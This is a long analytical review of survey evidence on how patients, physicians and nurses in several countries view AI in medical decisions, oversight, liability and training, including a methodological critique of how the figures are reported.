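| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| AI and doctors together, doctors make the final decision | 72.9% |
| AI and doctors together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and doctors together, AI makes the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

About 80% wanted a doctor to have the final say, and more than 90% were happy for AI to take part. This is some of the clearest survey evidence that patients want doctors to decide with AI's advice, because respondents could compare the alternatives side by side. The finding applies only to an AI that is no better than a doctor. Elsewhere in the survey, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. These results are compatible because someone can be willing to rely on a very accurate AI and still prefer a doctor who is just as good.

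Patients also preferred explainable AI, whose reasoning a person can follow. When asked to choose, 70.2% preferred "a high degree of accuracy" with a comprehensible decision path to "a higher accuracy" without one. They were not told how much accuracy they would be giving up. Someone might accept one more missed cancer in a thousand for an explanation but not fifty, so a hospital cannot tell from the 70.2% how much accuracy it may give up.

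### Health and region

Sicker patients were much more negative about AI. Of the 199 in very poor health who answered the general question, 56% had a negative view, compared with 7% of the 2,538 in very good health. Only 26.0% of patients in very poor health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 50.4% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious as AI is more likely to be used on them. They also point out that people with chronic illness are more prone to depression, which could make them more negative about most things, and have had more chances to experience bad care.

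Careless answers could also explain some of the link between very poor health and hostility to AI. The published tables list the answers on both health and AI from worst to best. If the form did the same, a patient who ticked the first box for every question would count as very ill and very hostile to AI. So few patients were in very poor health that a few dozen such forms would affect that group's results. But attitudes improved at each step from very poor to very good health, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

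COMFORT cannot rank countries, because about a fifth of the variation in answers was between hospitals rather than between patients at the same hospital. A country with one or two participating hospitals might therefore look enthusiastic only because of which hospitals took part. Busch and colleagues compare continents instead, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

| Hospitals in | Patients | Positive about AI in medicine | Prefer explainable AI | AI and doctors together, doctors decide | Worried AI could replace doctors |
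|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,764 | 55% | 68% | 77% | 66% |
| Asia | 3,473 | 62% | 63% | 67% | 51% |
| North America | 2,284 | 63% | 80% | 74% | 73% |
| South America | 1,336 | 53% | 81% | 72% | 58% |
| Africa | 728 | 51% | 72% | 69% | 58% |
| Australia | 221 | 48% | 73% | 80% | 71% |

At least two-thirds of patients on every continent wanted doctors and AI to work together, with the doctor deciding. Worry varied more by region. North American patients were the most positive about AI but also the most worried that it could replace doctors. "North America" here includes Mexico and Central America, so these results do not describe opinion in the United States specifically.

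### How old the answers are

COMFORT's fieldwork ended in November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. At the time, 13.4% of the patients had never heard of AI, and 58.6% knew only a little about it, for example from a television documentary. Far more people have used a chatbot since then, and opinion may have changed, as it did among the American public between the two polls by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026).

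*Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 outpatients who came for scans at a London hospital group between September 2023 and January 2024. It excluded inpatients and urgent cases to avoid burdening people who were acutely unwell, so it provides little evidence about patients like those who reported the poorest health in COMFORT. While 78% thought AI would be useful in health care, 50% would not trust a computer to make medical decisions and 23% would.

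In the London survey, 71% thought doctors should be responsible if AI is used for medical decisions. Maclean and colleagues read this as strong opposition to AI deciding alone, but a patient could want a doctor to answer for the software's mistakes without wanting the doctor to review each decision. The finding that 50% distrusted a computer's decisions is better evidence of such opposition.

### A safety-net hospital in San Francisco

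Safety-net hospitals treat people regardless of insurance or ability to pay. Their patients are often poorer than average, and lower-income adults were among the least comfortable with AI in Pew's poll. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports an electronic survey of patients of San Francisco's public hospital system from November 2024 to January 2025. The survey received 313 replies, a response rate of 5%.

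Most respondents (84%) knew of commercial uses of AI, but only 47% had heard of AI that summarises medical records, 43% of AI that diagnoses disease, and 40% of AI that predicts a patient's risk of illness or death. Patients who had heard of these uses did not necessarily know whether their own hospital had such a tool.

The researchers then described three situations in which AI would advise the patient's doctor. In one, AI predicted acute illness, such as early sepsis, and in another it predicted trouble from a chronic illness, such as a return to hospital. In the third, generative AI suggested treatment for a chronic condition, such as a change in diabetes medicine. About 64% of respondents would trust the recommendations, whether AI was predicting or suggesting treatment. Because the advice always went to a doctor, this figure measures trust in AI that works through a doctor. Separately,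 82% wanted clinicians to oversee AI, and 92% wanted to know when it was used in their care.

The 92% is in line with national findings. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* describes a November 2025 survey of American adults in which 54% wanted to give permission each time AI was used for a clinical purpose such as diagnosis, and another 32% wanted only to be told. The 92% could therefore include many people who would have asked for more than notice if the San Francisco survey had offered it.

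Patients who knew more about AI saw more benefit relative to risk in all five uses surveyed. Awareness accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in views of AI in outpatient care, and 9% for AI in medical records. Phelps and colleagues conclude that educating patients could build trust. It may, but as in the ARISE survey, patients may have learned about AI because they were already enthusiastic. COMFORT has the same limitation: 83.3% of its self-described AI experts were positive about AI in medicine, compared with 38.0% of patients who knew nothing about it.

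Patients could also explain in their own words what shaped their trust. Three researchers identified five themes in the comments, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, then assigned one theme to each of 939 responses. The most common themes were physician oversight of the AI and rigorous evidence that it works. The ranking is useful, but the exact counts depend on how a small model classified the responses, and a patient who mentioned both oversight and evidence could be counted under only one theme.

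### What reweighting can repair

Some groups of patients replied to the San Francisco survey much more often than others. Phelps and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each reply by the inverse of the completion rate in that patient's group. If 8% of one group and 2% of another replied, each reply from the second group would count four times as much as one from the first.

| Group | Share of replies | Share after weighting | Share of the hospital's patients |
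|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 23% | 30% | 42% |
| Asian | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| Black | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| White | 49% | 40% | 22% |
| Women | 47% | 48% | 55% |

Weighting closed only part of the gap between the respondents and the hospital's patients. Hispanic patients were under-represented by 19 points before weighting and 12 points after, and white patients were over-represented by 27 points before and 18 after. The true surplus of white respondents may be smaller, because some Hispanic respondents probably also ticked "white". The hospital seems to have put each patient in one group, since its categories add up to 100%, while the respondents' answers add up to well over 100%.

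Even perfect weights could not correct for who was willing and able to reply. The survey was electronic, and 71% of those who completed it had high technology literacy. Patients who struggle with email or web forms probably feel differently about AI in their care, and giving extra weight to people who completed the form does not add those patients' views. If 70% of the patients who did not reply wanted to be told about AI, the figure for all the patients contacted would be 71%, compared with 92% in the survey.

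### Men under surveillance for prostate cancer

Some men with prostate cancer put off treatment and have regular tests to check whether the disease is progressing, an approach called active surveillance. They repeatedly decide whether to continue or have treatment, and each round of scans and biopsies could involve AI. Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, surveyed 110 men on active surveillance in November and December 2025, mostly through a newsletter with about 2,700 subscribers.

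The men rated their trust from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The median was 8 for urologists, the doctors who manage their care, and 6 for AI in health care. Radiologists and pathologists, who read the scans and biopsies, also had a median of 8, compared with 7 for AI trained to do the same work. In both cases, the median difference between a man's ratings of the specialist and the AI was 0, so at least half of the men trusted the AI at least as much as the specialist. Chai and colleagues suggest that patients have known their urologist for years but find it harder to distinguish an unseen doctor from an unseen machine.

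The men then imagined that a doctor had confirmed they were eligible for both treatment and continued surveillance, and that an AI recommended one of the two. The most common responses were to consider the advice and then consult a doctor or do more research. Only 4 of the 110 would disregard advice to stay on surveillance, and 5 would disregard advice to have treatment. Three would accept advice to stay on surveillance without checking it, and none would accept advice to have treatment without checking it.

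The men could have low trust in AI and still be willing to consider its advice, because they would take that advice to a urologist, whom they rated 8, before deciding. The scenario also lowered the stakes, since a doctor had already found both options suitable. A median rating of 6 for AI shows little distrust. Only 12 men rated it 3 or below, and at least 8 of those 12 would still consider its advice to have treatment.

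This pattern extends beyond prostate cancer. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of research on cancer patients, found several studies in which trust in AI depended on a physician's endorsement rather than on the AI itself. Chai and colleagues suggest that patients may adopt AI-assisted care before they fully trust it. That is plausible, but the men were answering a hypothetical question and might respond differently to real advice to have surgery.

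When the men picked from a list of things that would raise their trust in AI, 55.5% chose evidence that it was more accurate than doctors, and 31.8% chose evidence that it was equally accurate. The gap was wider for patients' outcomes, with 46.4% choosing better outcomes and 15.5% equal ones. Many of these men, then, would not trust an AI more just because it was as good as a doctor. They also chose clear communication about when AI is in use (39.1%), limiting AI to a supporting role (38.2%), training doctors to use it (35.5%) and constant supervision (31.8%). Fewer than half (48.2%) listed a lack of human oversight among their concerns, whereas 82% in San Francisco wanted human oversight. The difference is probably due in part to the question format, since ticking an item on a list is a stronger sign of interest than agreeing with a statement.

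The sample is small and unusual. Readers of a newsletter about their own disease are likely to be better informed and more at ease online than most men with prostate cancer, and half of the respondents used ChatGPT. The newsletter's founder also co-wrote the study. Chai and colleagues did not record age, race or income, so the answers cannot be weighted by these characteristics.

### Trust in the health system

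The prostate survey suggests that patients extend to AI some of the trust they have in the people using it. A national survey is a better test of this idea, although its respondents were American adults in general rather than patients under treatment. In *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed 2,039 people from a probability panel in June and July 2023. They showed respondents a 90-second video about AI in health care, then asked them to rate how true it was that their health care system would use AI responsibly, and that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them.

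Most had low trust in responsible use (65.8%) and in protection from harm (57.7%). "Low" covers the bottom two of four answers, so it includes people with a little trust as well as those with none.

Nong and Platt measured general trust in the health system with 13 questions on matters such as competence and integrity, and divided respondents into high-trust and low-trust groups. The odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly were 4.29 times as high in the high-trust group, after adjusting for age, education, income and other differences. Odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. If 25% of the low-trust group trusted the system to use AI responsibly, odds 4.29 times as high would mean that about 59% of the high-trust group did.

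People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had about a third lower odds of trusting the system with AI. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference, which seems to conflict with the COMFORT and San Francisco patient surveys. However, Nong and Platt measured knowledge with a single true-or-false question about what AI can do, while the patient surveys asked people how familiar they were with AI, and their answers may partly reflect enthusiasm.

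People who trust their health system more also tend to trust its AI more, but the correlation is only about 0.32, according to the supplement by Nong and Platt. The two kinds of trust therefore share only about a tenth of their variation, and many people who trust their hospital in general do not trust it with AI. Because Nong and Platt surveyed people only once, the result also cannot show that better care would lead patients to accept AI.

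*Expectations of healthcare AI and the role of trust* (2025), which used the same survey, found that people who trusted their providers and the health system also expected more from AI. But only 19.55% thought it would improve their relationship with their doctor, and only 30.28% thought it would improve access to care. *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making Among Adults*, a Saudi survey, found that patients who were satisfied with their care trusted AI more, but those with a better relationship with their doctor trusted it less. Satisfied patients may extend their trust in the hospital to its AI, while patients who know their doctor well may see AI as a poor substitute.

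The closest thing to a 2026 follow-up is a survey commissioned by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body that works on standards for medical AI. It used the same panel as Nong and Platt but asked different questions, so it cannot show whether the 65.8% has risen or fallen. In the survey, 51% said AI makes them trust health care less, 12% said it makes them trust it more, and more than 80% said clear accountability measures would increase their trust (CHAI, 2026). These figures suggest that the influence runs both ways, with distrust of the health system leading people to doubt its AI, and AI in turn able to lower their trust in the system.

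Patients already in a hospital's care may start with more trust. *Patient expectations and experiences of health AI* (Platt, 2026) gives preliminary results from 431 patients of Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their trust was generally high. Patients who reported that their clinician had used an AI scribe viewed the clinician, the hospital and the notes much as other patients did. About a quarter may not have known that a scribe was in use. Patients were willing to have one at future visits but preferred to be asked or told each time.

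## Surveys of doctors and nurses

Most patients want a doctor to have the final say, but doctors have their own interests in how people and AI divide the work. AI can reduce their paperwork, but its mistakes can get them sued, and someone else often chooses the software.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, surveyed 1,081 physicians about AI in August 2023, 1,183 in the autumn of 2024, and 1,692 between 15 January and 2 February 2026. It did not check their answers against the software their hospitals had installed. Five smaller surveys, two from the United States and one each from Britain, Kenya and China, cover some of the same topics.

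### What the 81% counts

In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said their practice had adopted at least one of 17 listed uses of AI. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. The 81% is the survey's total for "any awareness or use", which adds the 9% who were unsure which of these tools their practice offered. Those physicians are not users in the ordinary sense, and their practices may offer none of the tools.

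| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses at least one listed tool | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which tools the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Uses none | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| AMA's headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The 2023 form had no "unsure" option, so the press release compares a narrow count with a broad one. On the narrow count, use nearly doubled, which is still very fast. The counts differ more on when use grew. In the headline figures, use appears to rise 28 points by 2024 and more slowly afterwards, whereas the share who named a tool rose 10 points by 2024 and 24 points afterwards. *Opportunities & Tensions* (Lozovatsky, 2025), an AMA presentation of the 2024 results, gave the 66% as the share using at least one tool, which overstated that share by 18 points.

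The AMA also lengthened the list from 15 uses to 17, which gave physicians two more ways to count as AI users. Only 1,342 of the 1,692 respondents in 2026 answered this question. If the other 350 used no AI, the share of users would be 57%. That assumption is extreme, but people with no interest in AI are probably the most likely to abandon a questionnaire about it.

Many physicians are unsure what counts as AI in the software they use. In the 2024 wave, 42% didn't know for certain whether they used AI tools for clinical purposes, and 54% didn't know whether they used them for administrative ones.

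### Notes and summaries before diagnosis

Physicians have adopted AI for organising information much faster than for diagnosis. The table gives the 2026 figures and those from the earlier waves. The last column gives the share of physicians who said in AMA (2023) that they were enthusiastic about each use, whether or not they had it.

| Use | Used in 2023 | Used in 2024 | Used in 2026 | Enthusiastic in 2023 |
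|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% | 40% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% | 43% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% | 54% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 5% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% | 39% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% | 38% |

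In 2023, more physicians used AI to help with diagnosis than to summarise charts. By 2026, the share using it for chart summaries had risen 20 percentage points, and the share using it for diagnosis had risen 6. The most common use in 2026 was summarising research, which does not involve a patient's record and could be done with a public chatbot. The 28% figure for visit notes includes billing software as well as AI scribes, so it is not the share of physicians who use a scribe.

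In 2026, 74% of physicians expected AI to help with diagnostic ability, second only to the 78% who expected it to make their work more efficient, so low expectations don't explain why physicians hold back from using it for diagnosis. Two other reasons seem more likely. A wrong sentence in a draft note is easier to fix than a wrong diagnosis, at least if the clinician notices it. Record software companies have also offered doctors AI tools for notes and summaries on a large scale, so the AMA's figures for use partly reflect which tools are available.

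The AMA's question about plans is a better guide to what physicians want than current use is. Among physicians who found a use relevant to their work, 64% already had chart summaries or expected to have them within the year, compared with 50% for draft replies and 45% for assistive diagnosis. The order is the same as in current use, but the relative gap between summaries and diagnosis is smaller.

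In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues surveyed 941 physicians at American teaching hospitals between January and November 2023. Among those who would use AI if allowed, 79% would use it for estimating patients' risks, 54% for image analysis, 40% for diagnosis and 15% for surgical decisions. About twice as many wanted risk estimates, which feed into a decision, as wanted a diagnosis. Notes and summaries were not among the seven uses listed, so the survey can't show whether these physicians would have put paperwork ahead of clinical work.

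In the same survey, 82% of the 795 physicians who could not use AI at work, or did not know whether they could, said they would use it if permitted. Of the 146 whose employers did permit it, 77 (53%) used it. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how far stated willingness overstates use, because physicians with permission may not have had a good tool available and the data are from 2023. Even so, the 82% is a better measure of openness to AI than of future use.

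Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues (2025) surveyed 929 British doctors in December 2023 and January 2024 for *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems*. In the previous year, 16% had used a diagnostic system, such as software that helps to read brain scans after a stroke, and 16% had used generative AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers asked each user about the system they used most.

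| Share who agreed | Diagnostic system (126 doctors) | Generative AI (113 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| It has increased my productivity | 45% | 62% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 62% | 19% |
| I have had enough training on it | 56% | 15% |
| I could explain its output to patients | 70% | 34% |
| I know how to raise concerns about it | 44% | 20% |

Each tool scores well on the task it is meant for. The other three rows matter more for supervision, because a doctor who can't explain an output or report a fault is less able to check the tool. Doctors were better prepared for the diagnostic systems, probably because hospitals buy those and train staff on them, while many doctors had started using chatbots on their own. Doctors' reluctance to use AI for diagnosis can therefore change. The figures for generative AI are surely out of date, because AI scribes and other built-in tools have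 spread widely since the fieldwork.

### Excitement, worry and skills

In 2026, 76% of physicians told the AMA that AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023 and 69% in 2024. The share who were more excited than concerned about AI rose less, from 30% in 2023 to 35% in 2024 and 37% in 2026, and the last increase could be due to chance. In all three surveys, 40% or 41% were equally excited and concerned. That answer fits both physicians with strong hopes and fears and those with no strong view, so it is weak evidence that physicians feel conflicted.

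These answers suggest that experience has persuaded more doctors that AI is useful but has not settled their worries. Patient privacy was the only area in which more physicians expected AI to do harm than good. In Britain, 52% of doctors were optimistic about AI in health care. Doctors who used AI were more optimistic than those who did not (63% and 47%), and male doctors were more optimistic than female doctors (61% and 43%). Pew found a similar gap between men and women among the American public.

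The AMA also reports that 88% of physicians are concerned that AI will lead to a loss of skills, including those who are only "mildly" concerned. On the survey's five-point scale, 70% chose one of the top two points when asked about current medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), 40% when asked about colleagues and 28% when asked about themselves.

Physicians worry more about other people's skills than their own, and most about the skills of people who are still learning. This makes sense if someone who has never read a chart unaided has more to lose than someone who has done it for decades. It would also fit people's common tendency to think they are less susceptible than others. Among physicians with under 10 years in practice, 35% were worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Only tests of clinicians can show whether skills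 decline.

Other clinicians had a related worry about relying on the software too much. In a survey of emergency and intensive care staff, described below, 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. That statement is hard to disagree with, since "over-reliance" already means relying on something too much. The Kenyan survey provides better evidence, because staff picked their main concern about AI and had to choose over-dependence over other worries. Of 33 staff, 17 picked over-dependence and 10 picked inaccurate recommendations.

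### Trust when the patient is very ill

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency departments, conducted between February and April 2025. For a stable patient on an ordinary ward, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations. The share fell to 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and to 44% each for a critically ill patient in intensive care and a newly arrived emergency patient without a diagnosis.

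The same people answered for all four patients, so differences between respondents can't explain the drop. It is consistent with the finding that the sickest hospital patients were the least willing to trust AI with a vital decision. But trust was lowest in the settings where most of these clinicians work, so they may have judged AI more strictly in the work they know best.

In the same survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI reaches its outputs increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues treat the 32-point gap as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency. The gap is weak evidence for this, because the first statement is about what would raise trust and the second is about how good AI is now. The 53% who did not agree with the second statement were not all calling AI unreliable, since the median answer was neutral and at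 most about a quarter of respondents can have disagreed.

Every respondent rated transparency as important or very important, so the ratings don't distinguish respondents who would refuse an unexplained tool from those who would merely like an explanation. They also don't show whether explanations help clinicians spot errors or only make them more comfortable.

Five of the doctors and other prescribers also worked through an invented case of septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. They were sceptical of AI for the early, routine steps, such as the first fluids, and more open to it for complicated later decisions, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which trust fell as patients got sicker. Perhaps doctors want AI's help where there is no standard protocol, but don't expect to trust it fully there.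 Five people are too few to establish this.

### How clinicians would like to supervise

Eleven Emory clinicians, six of them nurses, compared mock-ups of an alert about which fluid to give an infected patient. In one version, the software recommended a change and waited for the clinician to press "accept" or "reject". In the other, it had already changed the order, and a clinician who disagreed had to cancel the change. Ten of the 11 preferred the first version.

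Darla and colleagues caution that the alerts clinicians prefer may not work best, because busy staff can ignore an optional one. If the recommended fluid saves lives, a missed alert also does harm. Eight of the 11 clinicians preferred an alert that did not mention AI. The mock-ups differed in several ways at once and everyone saw them in the same order, so these preferences are suggestive at most. If the preference is real, it conflicts with openness about AI, which matters because clinicians who don't know that a recommendation came from AI can't allow for its typical mistakes.

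*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes AIFYA, a tablet program built on GPT-4 that staff at public hospitals in Bungoma County, Kenya, used before answering a survey. Staff entered a newborn's vital signs and their own observations, and the program returned a checklist of recommendations, each linked to the relevant page of Kenya's national protocols. They had to acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation before going on.

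Between September 2024 and June 2025, staff used the AI tool for 532 newborns. At the end, 33 of the 50 people trained on it completed a survey. Of these, 26 (79%) rated human oversight "extremely important" (11) or "very important" (15). Thirty of the 33 found the tool useful, including most of those who rated oversight highly.

Their caution was justified. Newborn specialists reviewed 118 of the program's recommendations and rated 75% correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or against the guidelines. The program's citations were correct 96% of the time, so a clinician who checked only the citations would have missed some of the errors. Many of the errors involved doses for extremely premature infants.

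The 79% is based on 26 people who had used only a supervised tool. It supports the view that front-line staff in a poorer health system also want supervision, but it doesn't show how much supervision they would give up to save time, because the question didn't ask them to weigh one against the other.

### What physicians ask for before they adopt a tool

In 2026, the AMA asked physicians to rate 21 features that might help them adopt an AI tool. Validation of safety and effectiveness by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, was important to 88%, and assurances about data privacy to 86%. But a majority called 19 of the 21 features important. Physicians could call every feature important, so the ratings mostly show which ones mattered least to them. Those were endorsement by leaders in their practice or specialty (48%) and use by other physicians they know (44%).

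Evidence was also a high priority in other surveys. Among the American academic physicians, 81% said that proof of a tool's usefulness in practice would encourage them to use it, and 73% said the same of a better fit with their existing workflow. Their two most common reservations were errors by AI (79%) and its potential to repeat human biases (62%). The AMA asked physicians what kind of evidence they look for and allowed two answers. Half chose peer-reviewed research, and 40% chose American clinical trials.

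Surveys in the United States and Britain found gaps in doctors' AI training. In the AMA survey, 73% of physicians had received some training in AI, but only 11% of those, or about 8% of all respondents, had received "a lot". While 92% were interested in more training, only 14% wanted it from AI companies. In Britain, 12% of doctors said they had been trained well enough to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, and 70% said they had not. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier.

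Physicians also want a say in choosing AI tools. In 2026, 55% wanted hospitals or practices to consult them and 30% wanted responsibility for the decision, much the same as in earlier waves. The share with at least an equal say in their practice's technology decisions fell from 48% in 2023 to 35% in 2024, and the share with no influence rose from 20% to 29%. In 2024, three-quarters said it was extremely or very important to be able to opt in or out of AI tools. The most popular arrangement, chosen by 43%, was for the practice to switch AI on by default and let physicians opt out.

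In *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Zhu, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied why doctors in Lanzhou, in China's poorest province, made so little use of diagnostic AI. They surveyed 166 hospital staff and medical students in January 2024 and interviewed 16 people. They tested seven possible influences on willingness to use AI, including expected usefulness, ease of use, trust and perceived risk. Only social influence, meaning what colleagues and superiors think and do, made a statistically significant difference. For each extra point on the five-point scale for social influence, the odds of intending to use AI were about three times as high.

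That result is fragile because only 33 of the 166 did not intend to use AI, which is too few to separate seven influences reliably. The odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.8 times as high. Testing seven influences at the usual threshold also gives a roughly 30% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The interviews were more informative. Most doctors knew of such systems only from outside their hospital, often from the internet, and Zhu and colleagues blame administrators for neither buying the software nor training anyone to use it.

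Social influence may matter even though the American physicians ranked their colleagues' use of a tool near the bottom of what would sway them. People may underrate how much they follow their peers, so doctors' stated reasons for adopting AI may not match their actual ones.

### Who is to blame when AI is wrong

Liability is a concern in all three AMA surveys. In 2023, 87% of physicians said that not being held liable for AI models' errors was important to adopting them, and 86% wanted their ordinary malpractice insurance to cover AI. In 2024, the figures were 82% and 83%.

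In 2026, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. A clear liability framework ranked highest, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of physicians put it first. Monitoring tools after their release averaged 3.4, and more oversight of AI medical devices averaged 3.6. Random ranking would give every option an average of 4.0, so physicians showed only a moderate preference for the liability framework.

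*How to ease physician concerns about health AI* (Henry, 2025) reports that 47% of physicians ranked more oversight of AI medical devices first in 2024. Liability was not among the five actions listed in that survey, so the results can't show whether it has since overtaken oversight. In 2026, requirements to tell patients about AI or to obtain their consent came last, with average ranks of 4.8 and 4.7. This does not mean physicians oppose them, since something has to come last in any ranking. Most of the public told Pew that disclosure matters a great deal, so it is not an obvious requirement to cut.

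In the British survey, 51% of doctors said they did not understand who is responsible if a decision involving AI turns out to be wrong, and 30% said they did. Even among doctors who used AI, only 37% said they understood. In Lanzhou, almost nobody worried about liability. One doctor explained this by saying that people cannot develop concerns about a system they hardly know, which suggests that doctors may begin to worry about liability after they start using AI.

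In November, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers had found American doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Earlier that month, the American Medical Association had called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

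Legal liability can affect how doctors supervise AI. A doctor who accepts bad advice may be liable for the harm, and one who rejects good advice may find it harder to defend the decision in court. If rejecting advice carries the greater legal risk, doctors have a reason to agree with the software whether or not it is right. A legal shield that protected only doctors who followed the AI would strengthen that incentive, whereas one that also covered reasoned disagreement would leave the final decision with the doctor. Patients may dislike either kind of shield, since most of the London outpatients thought doctors should be responsible.

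### Who answers, and who asks

These surveys differ widely in size, date and recruitment, and the people running some of them had a stake in the answers.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Recruitment | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | Aug 2023, autumn 2024, Jan–Feb 2026 | 1,081, 1,183 and 1,692 US physicians | From the AMA's own physician file in 2023 | A physicians' organisation that lobbies on AI liability |
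| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues | Jan–Nov 2023 | 941 US academic physicians | Training-programme coordinators forwarded it | Academic physicians |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | Dec 2023–Jan 2024 | 929 UK doctors | Random sample of the medical register | Mainly the Alan Turing Institute, a research body |
| Zhu and colleagues | Jan 2024 | 166 staff and students in Lanzhou | Senior clinicians' networks | University and independent researchers |
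| Darla and colleagues | Feb–Apr 2025 | 57 Emory clinicians | Emails, flyers and word of mouth | Researchers, several of them on a trial of a similar alert |
| Kuria and colleagues | Sept 2024–June 2025 | 33 Kenyan health workers | Staff trained on the tool | The tool's developers |

The British survey had the best sampling method, a random draw from all registered doctors, but only 929 of the roughly 30,000 contacted replied (3%). The researchers weighted the replies by age, sex, registration status and place of qualification, but this does not correct for any difference in interest in AI between doctors who replied and those who didn't. Coordinators at only 645 of the 4,405 American training programmes confirmed passing on the academic survey, and programmes keen on AI may have been more likely to pass it on.

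The effect of having too many technology enthusiasts among respondents can be roughly estimated from the AMA's first survey. About 49% of its respondents described themselves as early adopters of technology, and 76% of that group saw an advantage in AI, compared with 55% of everyone else. If only 30% of all physicians were early adopters, the overall figure would fall from 65% to about 61%, still a majority. The bias could be larger if interest in AI itself, rather than in technology generally, affected who replied.

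The AMA funds its surveys and writes the questions, and it added liability to the ranking the same year it called for legal protection. The answers may still be sincere, and the British survey, whose researchers represent no physicians' group, also found doctors unsure about responsibility. The risk of bias is greater when developers assess their own tool. Staff at the Kenyan hospitals knew who had trained them, so although the survey was anonymous, politeness probably influenced some of the 30 out of 33 who called the tool useful.

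These surveys included few nurses. The AMA, British and American academic surveys included only doctors, while the Emory survey had 12 nurses and the Kenyan survey had 11. At Emory, the nurses most wanted AI to interpret images and to predict sepsis and deterioration, while the intensive care doctors preferred help choosing antibiotics. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

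## Surveys that put the same questions to clinicians and patients

In 2026, 76% of American physicians told the AMA that AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, while 37% of the public told Pew that it would lead to better health. The surveys differed in ways that could each account for part of the gap. The AMA asked about physicians' work and Pew about patients' health, and the surveys ran months apart and offered different answer options.

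A paired survey asks clinicians and patients the same question at the same time and recruits them in the same way. Quirks of wording and timing then affect both groups, and roughly cancel out when the share of one group giving a particular answer is subtracted from the other's. They don't cancel completely, because a patient asked about AI in medical decisions thinks about being treated, while a doctor may also think about being sued. A survey of both groups can also ask one group to guess what the other thinks, then check the guess against the other group's answers. Several surveys that report on clinicians and patients side by side, including Gallup's, are not strictly paired.

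### What clinicians think patients think

The polling firm Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profit organisations concerned with the cost of health care, published two linked surveys on 10 November 2026. One covered more than 1,000 primary care physicians and the other 5,330 adults, according to Owens and Bettelheim (2026) in *Axios Future of Health Care*. Among adults who had seen a primary care provider in the past year, 56% were comfortable letting AI decide on a diagnosis or treatment if the clinician could "change or override" its decision. Only 36% of the clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*.

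News reports have slightly overstated the patients' answer. Vaidya writes that over half of Americans are comfortable "only if" a clinician can review and override the decisions. The 56% describes people who had recently seen a primary care provider, not all adults. It also doesn't show that these people would object without an override, because that would require a second figure for comfort without one. Yesil says trust rises significantly when a provider keeps final oversight, but doesn't give the level of trust without it.

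"Change or override" is also weaker than "review", because the AI's decision stands if the provider does nothing. Some of the 56% may have accepted that arrangement, and others probably pictured a doctor checking every decision before it took effect.

Gallup concludes that providers underestimate how comfortable their patients are, but the two percentages it compares measure different things. The 56% is the share of patients who are comfortable, and the 36% is the share of clinicians who think patients in general are. The 20-point gap is much too wide to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the clinicians' figure is only about 3 points before weighting. But even if every clinician knew that 56% of patients were comfortable, some would say yes and others no when asked whether their patients are comfortable, and the share saying yes could be 36%. A better test would ask clinicians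 how many of every 100 patients are comfortable and compare the average guess with 56.

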